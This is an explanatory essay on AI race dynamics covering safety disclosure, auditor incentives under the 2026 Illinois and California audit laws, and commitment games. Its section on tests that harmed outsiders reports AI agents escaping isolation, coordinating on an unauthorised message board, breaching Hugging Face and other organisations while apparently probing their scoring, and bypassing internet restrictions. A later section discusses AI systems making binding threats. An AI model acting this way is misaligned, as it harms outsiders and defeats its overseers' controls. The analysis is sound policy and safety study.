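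The launch of the Sputnik satellite, also in October 1957, is their example of the opposite effect. President Eisenhower had not prioritised speed in the American satellite programme, partly because his government underestimated Soviet progress. Sputnik publicly proved that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead. Eisenhower then changed his priorities, and the United States launched a satellite four months after Sputnik, following a failed attempt in December.

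These cases show that leaders react to news about a rival's position, but they are weak evidence for the models. The missile figures are partly evidence against them, because the United States went from 40 missiles in 1961 to more than 1,000 in 1965, so most of the build-up came after it discovered that it was ahead. The models are also about how careful rivals are, which the size of an arsenal doesn't measure. Sputnik hurt American prestige as well as revealing a capability, so it is hard to say how much of the reaction came from the information itself.

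### Why silence should be bad news

Khrushchev chose what to reveal, and he made a boast that nobody could check. An AI developer that publishes a safety report also chooses what to reveal, even if every figure in the report is genuine. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each explained why this choice might not matter.

Suppose a safety test gives a score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. Developers can hide their scores but can't fake them, and publishing costs nothing. If outsiders assume a silent developer scored 50, the average, every developer above 50 gains by publishing. Those still silent then average 25, so everyone above 25 publishes too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until every developer with a score above 0 has a reason to publish. Outsiders can therefore assume that a silent developer scored 0, and no law has to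 require disclosure.

The argument works only if outsiders know that the developer has a score. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that when they don't, staying silent can be better than disclosing a bad result. Suppose that 75 of 100 developers have run the test, and that the other 25 can't prove they haven't. Of the 75, the 25 who scored below 33 stay silent, and their average score is about 17. Outsiders can't tell them from the 25 who never ran the test, who would average 50 if they did. Outsiders therefore expect a silent developer to score about 33, so a developer with a score of 20 looks better by saying nothing.

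In general, if a proportion *q* of developers have a result, those who score below

100 × √(1 − *q*) / (1 + √(1 − *q*))

stay silent. If 96 of the 100 have run the test, the cut-off falls to about 17, and 16 developers still hide a bad result behind the 4 who have none. It reaches zero only when outsiders know that everyone has run the test.

A developer that can run many tests can mislead readers even more. If it runs five unrelated tests of this kind and publishes only the best result, it can expect to report about 83, although its average score is 50. Readers can allow for this only if they know that the developer ran five tests.

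### What AI developers publish and omit

Voluntary safety reports leave outsiders in roughly the position Dye described. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers of large AI models on how much they disclose, reported that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The average can also change when the questions or the companies change, so the fall doesn't prove that any one company became more secretive.

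Companies tended to disclose evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks, but they said little about their methods, involved few third parties, and gave too little detail for others to reproduce the results. They also seldom reported how much the test material overlapped with the training data. A model that has seen the questions before may score well by remembering the answers, so readers can't interpret the score without knowing the overlap.

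The index scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all five came out near the middle. It attributes this to major companies wanting to avoid very low rankings but having little reason to be highly transparent. The scores fit Dye's theory, since the market seems not to assume that a company making a partial report is hiding bad news. They also fit simpler explanations, such as the cost of reporting and the fear of helping competitors.

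Dye's argument implies that a useful safety report has to include which tests the developer ran as well as the results. A developer could publish a list of tests before it starts and later give a result for each, including "not run". Attestation could help, because if every test had a signed and numbered record, withholding one would leave a visible gap. A law requiring developers to publish their results would also have to require the tests, since otherwise developers would have a reason to test less.

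Even a complete list of tests can't show that the tests were good or that the developer tried hard to find problems. Outside testers could judge this, though they have incentives of their own.

### The case for disclosure

Disclosure can correct an unfounded fear of being behind. Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing to help develop the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. AI developers may face similar uncertainty. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on role-playing games about an AI race, notes that AI research has become much more secretive and that people with only public information may misjudge where developers stand in the race.

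Disclosure also lets rivals respond to each other. The two race models leave this out because each side chooses its safety level only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change their speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate *g*, where 1 is a firm's top speed. Whenever the leading model is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If each can see the other's progress, both may advance only as fast as safety knowledge, because each knows that if it sped up, the other would too.

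Hidden progress weakens that threat. If a firm can conceal its internal models for a time *L*, it can race unnoticed and gain a lead of *L* × (1 − *g*). If safety advances at half of top speed (*g* = 0.5) and the delay is six months, the lead is worth three months of work at full speed. Fudenberg and Koh find that the effect of the delay depends on how dangerous racing is. If the danger is low, the firms won't hold back for long even if they see each other's work at once. If it is high enough, they can sustain restraint whatever the delay. In between, restraint lasts only if the delay is short, so it would help to place an outside evaluator in each company to report on models before their release. Openness can help rivals slow down together, but it can also help them collude, as published prices once helped a cartel.

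More transparency doesn't always help, however. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), studies firms that can't restart once they stop and aren't sure whether their rival would ever stop. When trust is moderate, faster detection can at first eliminate an outcome in which both stop immediately, because each firm loses little by waiting to see the other stop first. Still faster detection makes immediate stopping possible again.

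Disclosure can also expose unsafe practice to customers, regulators and the public, who can then object to it, but competitors will see it too. In Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1 but raised that player's own risk of a setback. Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after a rival had done so, with odds about 1.8 times as high in the fullest statistical model. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, and those ahead took fewer.

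These results came from an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, after the data did not support Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered hypotheses. All the players could see their rival's moves, so the experiment can't show whether hiding them would have made anyone safer. It does suggest that disclosing a competitor's carelessness can make others careless too, as well as shame the competitor.

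### Safety work or capability?

The race models give little direct support to a compromise in which developers publish what they do about safety but keep their capabilities secret. The models by Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al. vary only what each side knows about capability, and no developer sees a rival's precautions before choosing its own. Their results support secrecy about capability when rivals are close and a small lead is decisive, and openness when the gap is wide. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* favours early disclosure of capability, because others can tell from a firm's progress whether it is holding back.

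The close-race example suggests why a developer might not want to reveal its precautions. Suppose A, with a capability of 1.5, publicly commits to complete safety. Its score is then 0.5, so B, with a capability of 1.4, can win with a safety level just under 0.9. The risk of disaster falls from 90% to about 10%, which is better for the rest of the world, but A loses the race. A would therefore want B to accept the same precautions first, and would need a way to check that B had.

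Sharing safety techniques carries a different risk from reporting on precautions. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models states that avoid the most dangerous versions of a technology. If those versions become somewhat safer, the states may start using them, which can cancel the benefit or even raise the total risk. A large enough improvement in safety still reduces the total risk.

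Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that once disclosure shows a state is far behind, its rivals could share technology with it or pay it, so that it has less reason to race. This would be harder between near equals, where disclosure is most dangerous in a decisive race.

Confidential disclosure might reduce the risk of speeding up a race. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* suggests that mandatory transparency could help even if only government officials received the information. Officials could then look for unsafe practices without telling a rival how close the race is. But players in the paper's simulation games very often stole models or algorithmic secrets, so a rival might find out anyway. The public would also have to trust the officials who read the reports.

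## Auditors and testers as a source of failure

An outside auditor could find the bad results that a developer leaves out of its safety report. But if the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor can lose a client by reporting honestly. Testing can also cause damage. In 2026, AI models broke into the computers of outside organisations while developers were testing what the models could do.

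### Why a paid auditor turns lenient

Suppose an auditor earns a profit of $2 million a year from one developer and hopes to keep it as a client for five more years, so the relationship is worth *V* = $10 million. The auditor then finds a serious violation. Reporting it would raise the chance of losing the client by *r* = 40 percentage points, so honesty costs $4 million on average. If the auditor hides the violation, there is a probability *p* = 10% that someone finds out, and the auditor would then lose *L* = $15 million in fines and other business. Hiding it costs only $1.5 million on average. The auditor gains by hiding the violation whenever

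*r* × *V* > *p* × *L*

Doubling the chance of discovery would raise the cost of hiding to $3 million, which is still too little. But if a regulator assigned the auditor and fixed its fee, the developer could not punish an honest report by hiring someone else. *r* would then be zero, and even a small chance of discovery would keep the auditor honest, unless the developer paid a bribe.

An auditor can be lenient without lying outright, by skipping a test, accepting a weak explanation or describing a serious fault in mild words. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by investors and the other by the companies it rates. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake.

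Reformers have long known about the problem. Three former heads of the American financial regulator supported making companies change their auditors regularly, but the 2002 accounting reform did not require it. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

### The experiment in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested such a change in pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required factories with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the air and water, and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator.

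An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors often didn't take all the measurements.

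The experiment covered all 473 plants subject to these audits in two industrial regions. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a new system in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 continued to hire their own auditors. Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

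Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the engineers' readings.

Under the old system, about 29% of readings across all pollutants falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system reduced this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring better auditors.

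About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others. The fall was clear for water pollution but not for air pollution, and most of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been chance. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits, so plants slightly above them had less reason to change. The 0.21 figure also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14.

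The experiment can't show which part of the new system mattered most, because the researchers introduced most of it as a package. Reported pollution jumped in the second year, when they began paying auditors for accuracy. This suggests that the payment helped, but they didn't assign it to a random subset of auditors. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. For example, if factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with repeat visits.

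### From factories to AI developers

An AI developer that hires its own auditor creates the same conflict of interest as a factory that does. The remedy used in Gujarat is harder to apply to AI, partly because the engineers there could measure the same chimney again and compare the result with a numerical limit. A second team could similarly repeat a test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks, but an AI auditor must also judge whether a company's precautions are adequate and whether its managers follow their own procedures. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, lists such judgements as a main difference between AI audits and the financial or privacy audits companies already know. Two honest teams could disagree about these judgements, so a disagreement would be weaker evidence that the first team had been lenient.

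The market for AI audits is also likely to be smaller than Gujarat's. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year, and each audit team could audit up to 15 plants. Only a few companies train the largest AI models, so an AI auditor could lose much of its income by losing one client. Random assignment works less well when few auditors are qualified and several have recently worked for the company being audited.

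Honest reports are also useful only if a regulator acts on them. In the year before the experiment, about 10% of the plants that later filed audits had lost their water or electricity at least once as a penalty. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the regulator was involved from the start, approved the measures and was part of the study team. Better auditors would do little for a government that does not want to know about violations.

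The secretariat in the earlier example could assign and pay the auditors for states A and B, but A and B govern it together, so each could object to auditors it considered too strict or too close to the other side. Repeat visits would also expose the same secrets to a second team.

### The audit laws of 2026

Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits do not begin until January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). They apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenues above $500 million.

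The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) lets the developer choose and pay its auditor. The fee may not depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. These rules prevent a crude bribe, but the hope of being hired again next year can still make an auditor lenient. The auditor doesn't need state approval, and the audit provisions don't limit how many years it can stay with a client or provide for repeat tests by a second team.

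The developer must give the auditor all the materials it reasonably needs. To protect secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict taking notes or keeping copies. These restrictions leave less evidence for anyone who later checks the auditor's work. The auditor gives its report to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a version with "appropriate redactions" and send that version to the state. In Gujarat, the auditor's report went to the regulator as well as to the factory.

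The audit is also based on the developer's own safety plan. Under the act, each large developer writes a plan that defines which capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk and how it will respond to them. The auditor checks whether the plan covers the required subjects and whether the developer follows it. A company could therefore set a very high threshold for danger, never reach it, and pass an honest audit.

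California took a different approach in two laws of September 2026, which regulate auditors but don't require developers to hire one. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for the "independent verification organizations" it will designate. The agency must also have procedures for suspending an organisation for conflicts of interest, false statements or lapses in cybersecurity. The companies being assessed may pay these organisations market rates, but again the payment may not depend on the result. The organisations must report to the state every year on their methods and funding, but the law does not require them to report their findings about any particular company.

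The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of compliance with state AI rules. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not assess their own work, and anyone who was responsible for a system must wait 12 months before auditing it. The final law bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the company they are auditing only while they are taking part in the audit. An earlier version would also have barred them from joining the company for 12 months afterward. An auditor who hopes to work for the company after the audit therefore still has a reason to please it.

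AB 1405 contains some useful protections. Auditors must state what they could not examine and keep their evidence for ten years. Their employees can report misconduct to the state. The state can remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's independence rules instead of the act's.

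| System | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who admits auditors | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The factory | The regulator | The factory or the regulator |
| Gujarat, experiment | The researchers, at random | A central fund | The regulator | The regulator |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | Nobody, though the act requires expertise | The developer |
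| California SB 813 | The developer, if it wants an assessment | Usually the developer | A state agency | The developer, or the agency by withdrawing its designation |
| California AB 1405 | Whoever orders the audit | Usually the audited company | A state agency, by registration | The client, or the agency by striking the auditor off |

As written, the two Californian laws resemble the old system in Gujarat, where the state also approved auditors and could remove them from its list. They could still help create a system closer to the one tested in the experiment. A state with a list of qualified auditors could assign them at random, collect their fees from developers and pay other auditors to repeat a sample of the tests. None of the three laws provides for this.

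Fear of lawsuits may also make audits more lenient. Cooley warns that an audit report could become evidence in court or a "roadmap" for regulators, and advises companies to review how far legal privilege applies to the audit process. Under SB 813, a court may consider an audit when someone sues over harm from an AI system, though the audit doesn't decide the case. A company can therefore gain from a favourable report and lose from a critical one, which gives it another reason to seek a lenient auditor.

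### Voluntary auditors and embedded evaluators

Some companies have also promised outside checks that no law requires. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development*, 2026). Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it. But the voluntary accord has no legal force, so it gives nobody outside a company the legal power to choose the auditor, set its fee or prevent its dismissal.

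Earlier that month Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged the same. Embedded evaluators could examine models long before release, when an annual auditor might not know the models exist. Fudenberg and Koh's race model suggests that this early knowledge can help rivals hold back.

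The evaluators would still depend on the company for access. Under a voluntary pledge, the company can also choose whom to admit and end the arrangement if the findings are inconvenient. An evaluator who shares an office with a company's engineers for a year may also come to see its problems as the engineers do. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot remain impartial, even if they try. A fixed term, outside funding and a right to report directly to a regulator would reduce these risks.

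### Rules that companies support

One criticism of the new laws is that AI companies backed rules that suit them. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) reports that lawmakers were seeking a "de facto" national standard at the urging of industry lobbyists. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois bill, according to ChatAI's *Illinois Could Become First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits*. An Anthropic representative said the bill would formalise several measures that leading developers already took voluntarily. A critic could reply that such a law requires little of these developers, while an official audit helps them reassure customers and investors.

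Supporters can answer that a legal duty binds companies that would otherwise drop the practice when it became expensive, as well as competitors that never adopted it. Illinois also went further than the earlier California and New York laws on AI developers, which do not require an independent audit. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, presents California's SB 813 as a response to a federal government that is "unable or unwilling" to assess the risks. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the Californian laws were a first step towards audit requirements.

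Industry support or opposition is a poor guide to how strict a rule is. In Gujarat, factories went to court to abolish the old audit system, even though it had barely restrained them. The details of a law are better evidence, and both critics and supporters can check them. In Illinois, for example, the developer chooses the auditor.

### Tests that harmed outsiders

An evaluation of a model's hacking skills typically gives the model practice computers to attack. If the test environment is faulty, the model may reach real computers, whose owners have not agreed to take part and may not know a test is under way.

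Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that it had been attacked. Four days later, OpenAI found that the likely attackers were its own AI agents, which are models that can carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents had broken in between 11 and 13 July during a cyber evaluation, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026).

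METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the evaluation calculated their scores, rather than to steal the answers. If so, the test's scoring helped cause the attack.

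Anthropic disclosed a separate set of breaches on 30 July. Three of its models had broken into three real organisations during evaluations dating back to April, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026). Anthropic attributed the breaches to mistakes in the test setup. Malicious software from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. The breaches were small compared with many criminal attacks, but Anthropic publicly disclosed them roughly three months or more after the first of these evaluations.

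Mistakes in a test's set-up become more dangerous as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a fully simulated network. The model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). OpenAI's protections against hacking were switched off, so these figures don't describe the product customers use.

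Suppose, however, that a developer runs 10,000 evaluations and accidentally leaves 10 of them connected to real computers. If the model attacks outside targets at the older model's rate, the developer can expect 0.6 real attacks. At the newer model's rate, it can expect about three, even though its staff made no more mistakes. The rate in a real network could be higher or lower than in the simulation.

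### What the tests revealed and what followed

OpenAI learned from the breaches that hundreds of agents could coordinate an attack despite its attempts to isolate them, and both companies learned that their test environments were less secure than they had believed. If nobody had tested the models, customers might have discovered these abilities after release, when many more people could have used them.

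But outsiders suffered the harm, and the developers could have learned much of this without involving them. The British simulation showed that a model tended to attack targets it had not been assigned, and it did so with no real organisation within the model's reach. The simulation could not have exposed the faults in OpenAI's or Anthropic's own test environments, but a separate team could have looked for those faults before any capable model ran there. The case for testing dangerous abilities is therefore much stronger than the case for testing them on a system that might be connected to the internet.

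Both companies slowed some of their work afterwards. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Halting the evaluations protected outsiders but also suspended one of the independent checks on Anthropic's models.

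OpenAI's new precautions did not prevent another failure. On 20 September, an agent in a training run bypassed its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then announced a wider pause on both training and evaluations until it was confident in additional safeguards.

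The new audit laws focus more on auditors' honesty and competence than on the safety of their tests. California can suspend a designated organisation for poor cybersecurity. Illinois requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 72 hours, but most of the act's definition covers only incidents that cause death or injury, or more than $1 billion in damage. The definition also includes a model deceiving its developer to escape control in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour. A developer whose test led to a break-in like the one at Hugging Face could therefore argue that the act did not require it to report the break-in.

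## Binding commitments used as threats

A device that binds A to a promise can also bind A to a threat, as the deposit in the earlier example did. The danger depends largely on whether B can bind itself too and how soon each side learns what the other has done, as the game of chicken shows.

### The game of chicken

Two drivers, A and B, speed towards each other on a narrow road. Each can yield by swerving, or stand firm. Each most wants the other to yield, and a collision is the worst outcome for both. A's number comes first in each pair.

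| | B yields | B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A stands firm | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the earlier race between two states, racing was the better choice whatever the other side did. In chicken, the better choice depends on what the other driver does. A does better to stand firm if the other driver will yield (4 instead of 3), and to yield if the other driver won't (1 instead of 0).

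Suppose only A can commit, and A locks its steering wheel where B can see it. B can now get 1 by yielding or 0 by colliding, so it yields and A gets 4.

Now suppose both drivers can lock their wheels but neither can see the other do it. If B stands firm with probability *p*, A can expect 3(1 − *p*) + *p* = 3 − 2*p* by yielding and 4(1 − *p*) by standing firm. These are equal when *p* is one half, and the same calculation applies to B. So in one stable outcome, each driver stands firm half the time, they collide a quarter of the time, and each expects a payoff of 2. In the other stable outcomes, one driver always stands firm and the other always yields, but the game doesn't determine which driver yields. Locking the wheels also removes the drivers' chance to swerve at the last moment.

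A worse collision should make both drivers more careful, provided each judges the other correctly. If it were worth −10 instead of 0, each would stand firm only one time in 12, and they would collide once in 144 games. But if each thinks there is only a 5% chance that the other will stand firm, both will lock their wheels and collide. This double mistake is easy to make. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) points out that each player may sincerely expect the other to swerve.

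### Whom the power to commit helps

The power to commit rarely hurts the party that has it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report on the dangers of interaction between AI systems, credits this result to von Stengel and Zamir (2010) and to Letchford and colleagues (2013). The basic reason is that the party can always commit to what it would have done anyway, including a random mixture of choices, and will commit to something else only if it expects to do better.

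A can still misjudge how others will respond. Hammond and colleagues give the example of Red Lobster, a restaurant chain that promised customers "Endless Shrimp" and later went bankrupt, which some accounts attribute partly to the offer. The result also assumes that the other side sees the commitment before responding. When both drivers could lock their wheels unseen, each had an expected payoff of only 2.

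The result doesn't cover the other party's payoff. In chicken, A's commitment leaves B with 1, when both could have had 3 if both had yielded. In the earlier race between two states, A could raise B's payoff from 1 to 3 by binding itself to hold back if B did so first. Whether a new commitment device benefits everyone therefore depends on the situations in which people use it, which its inventor can't control.

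### Extortion

A kidnapper has to convince the family both that the hostage will suffer if they don't pay and that the hostage will go free if they do. The second is often harder, because a kidnapper who already has the money may prefer killing the hostage to leaving a witness.

A device that guarantees a hostage's release on payment can make kidnapping profitable. Suppose a family would pay $1 million for a hostage's certain return, and thinks the chance of release is 30% if it refuses to pay and 50% if it pays. Paying adds only 20 percentage points, so the family will pay at most $200,000. That is too little for a kidnapper who would need at least $400,000 to justify the effort and risk of prison. With the device, paying raises the chance of release from 30% to 100%, so the family will pay up to $700,000 and the kidnapping becomes profitable. A family whose relative is already a hostage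 would welcome the device, but without it the kidnapper would have had no reason to take the hostage.

Hammond and colleagues make the same point about ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. Ransomware is more effective if the hacker can credibly promise to restore the data. Some tools proposed for verification could make that promise credible. A hacker could put the decryption key in a trusted execution environment, with a program that releases it when payment arrives, and the victim could use attestation to check the program.

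AI could also widen the range of demands that a threat can enforce. A minefield enforces one simple demand, that nobody cross it. A ruler who wants a neighbour to lift sanctions, withdraw troops and silence its broadcasters needs someone to judge whether the neighbour has complied, and that person might hesitate to order an attack. An AI system that controlled weapons could both judge compliance and launch the attack. Hammond and colleagues warn that coercion could become more frequent if such systems make threats credible even when the demands are complicated. They add that some threats may be credible only if no human can intervene, which gives governments a reason to hand the decision to a machine, as the builders of automatic retaliation systems did.

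Potential victims can use commitments too. If a law froze the bank accounts of a victim's family as soon as a kidnapping became known, the kidnapper could not expect a ransom. A state that never negotiates with terrorists may sacrifice some hostages but save more people later. But such a policy deters only those who know about it before they act.

### Commitment races

If the first to commit gains the most, each party has a reason to hurry. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, set out this danger in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). His argument has roughly five steps:

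1. Some agents choose only by the expected consequences. They don't care whether their present options result from someone else's bad behaviour.
2. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating. It will also give in to a believable threat itself, unless it fears for its reputation. Kokotajlo calls these agents both "bullies" and "cowards".
3. Whoever commits first can therefore shape what the others do. "First" here refers to what the agents know: B is second if it learns of A's commitment before making its own.
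4. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit early, even though they would all be better off if they first learned more about the world and one another.
5. Agents that commit without knowing of each other's commitments may lock in a disaster for everyone.

He illustrates the last step with two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies but define bullying differently. The systems must divide 100 hours on a shared computer, of which A can use all 100 and B at most 50. A well-known fair-division rule proposed by John Nash maximises the product of the two sides' gains and would give each 50 hours. Another, by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained, which is about 67 hours for A and 33 for B. If A has bound itself to the second rule and B to the first, they demand a total of 117 hours. Each considers the other's demand bullying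 and punishes it, although neither set out to exploit anyone.

Reputation weakens the second step. When B faces a driver who has locked the wheel, refusing to yield leaves B only 1 point worse off. If this persuades one later opponent to yield along with B instead of standing firm, B gains 2 points. Kokotajlo agrees that reputation usually prevails when the stakes are low. But if the collision were worth −100, refusing would leave B 101 points worse off, and B would have to change the behaviour of 51 later opponents to make up for it. A state that faces one very large threat may not expect that many later tests of its resolve.

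B could also refuse on principle to reward threats. If A knows this, A gains nothing by threatening B. But the refusal is itself a commitment, and B has to make it known before A commits, so B too has a reason to hurry. B also has to distinguish threats from tough but legitimate offers, which the two AI systems in the example failed to do.

Waiting has advantages too, since a driver who looks before locking the wheel can avoid a collision. Let *q* be the probability that B has already locked its wheel. If A locks its own without looking, it can expect 4(1 − *q*). If A looks first, it gets 1 when B has committed and perhaps 3 when B hasn't, so A should wait whenever *q* is above one half. But if A fears that B would use any delay to commit first, it expects only 1 from waiting, and committing without looking seems better until *q* reaches three-quarters. Fear of losing the race can therefore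 raise the risk of collision that A will accept from one half to three-quarters. Kokotajlo expects agents to weigh the value of learning more, but he thinks they would still commit earlier than is good for them as a group.

Kokotajlo also considers the objection that people seldom make devastating threats. He replies that an AI system could bind itself by changing its own code, might be more believable than a person, and might be harder to retaliate against. He hopes that an AI system would reject the argument for hurrying to make commitments, as a sensible person ignores a salesman's "last chance" offer, but he wouldn't rely on it. He isn't certain that the problem is a big one, and his argument is weaker for agents that care how a demand came about, as most people do.

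### How verification affects the race

A commitment can influence others only if they find out about it, so the speed of verification matters. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives an example in its April 2026 research agenda. Two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. Because each takes time to check the other's actions, both demands may be final before either system discovers the conflict.

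Suppose two parties each plan to lock in a demand at a random moment in the same 100 days, and each would give way if it learned in time that the other had committed first. If checking takes 30 days, there is a 51% chance that both will commit before either finds out (1 − 0.7²). If checking takes one day, the chance is about 2%. Fast verification therefore makes it much less likely that both will commit, but it also makes committing first more rewarding, because the other side is more likely to find out while it can still give way.

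The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that an escape clause would be enough to solve the problem of incompatible commitments. With such a clause, each system could demand 60% unless it found that the other had made an incompatible commitment. But if B knows that A will back down from a clash, B can exploit this by making a high demand and sticking to it, so A may prefer a commitment without the clause.

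### Promises that depend on other promises

Conditional commitments can still keep the two states in the earlier example from racing. Suppose A and B each hand their decision to a program that can read the other side's program. Both submit the same program, which holds back if the other program is identical to it and otherwise races. Both states then hold back and get 3. If B submits a different program, A's program races and B gets at most 1, so B has no reason to switch.

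The same method can support much worse agreements. In every row of the table, each program follows the plan as long as the other does, and races otherwise.

| Plan | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| B holds back, and A races 60% of the time | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Both race 90% of the time and hold back together 10% of the time | 1.2 | 1.2 |

A state that abandons any of these plans gets at most 1, so neither gains by leaving on its own. In the second plan, A extorts B, which accepts 1.2 because A would otherwise race all the time. The third is bad for both states, but neither can escape it without the other. Members of a cartel could bind one another in the same way.

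Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet published the commitment folk theorem in 2010. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's summary of such theorems, conditional commitments can support any achievable combination of payoffs that gives each player at least what it could guarantee for itself. The theorem shows that good agreements are possible, but it doesn't determine which agreement the parties will reach.

That choice can bring back the original conflict. Two drivers in the game of chicken could agree to toss a coin to decide who yields, which would give each 2.5 on average. But if A believes B would yield anyway, A expects 4 without the coin and turns it down. B may believe the same about A. Even a driver who doesn't believe the other would yield has a reason to claim to, because it might get them better terms.

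### Making the clash harmless

One proposed remedy, the *safe* Pareto improvement, removes the damage this disagreement can do, even if the disagreement itself remains. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and none worse off. A safe one makes no party worse off whatever would otherwise have happened, so the parties don't have to agree on how their conflict would have ended.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) explains the idea with two imaginary countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each can send its army to demand the desert or only defend its existing territory. If both demand the desert, they fight a devastating war.

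| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

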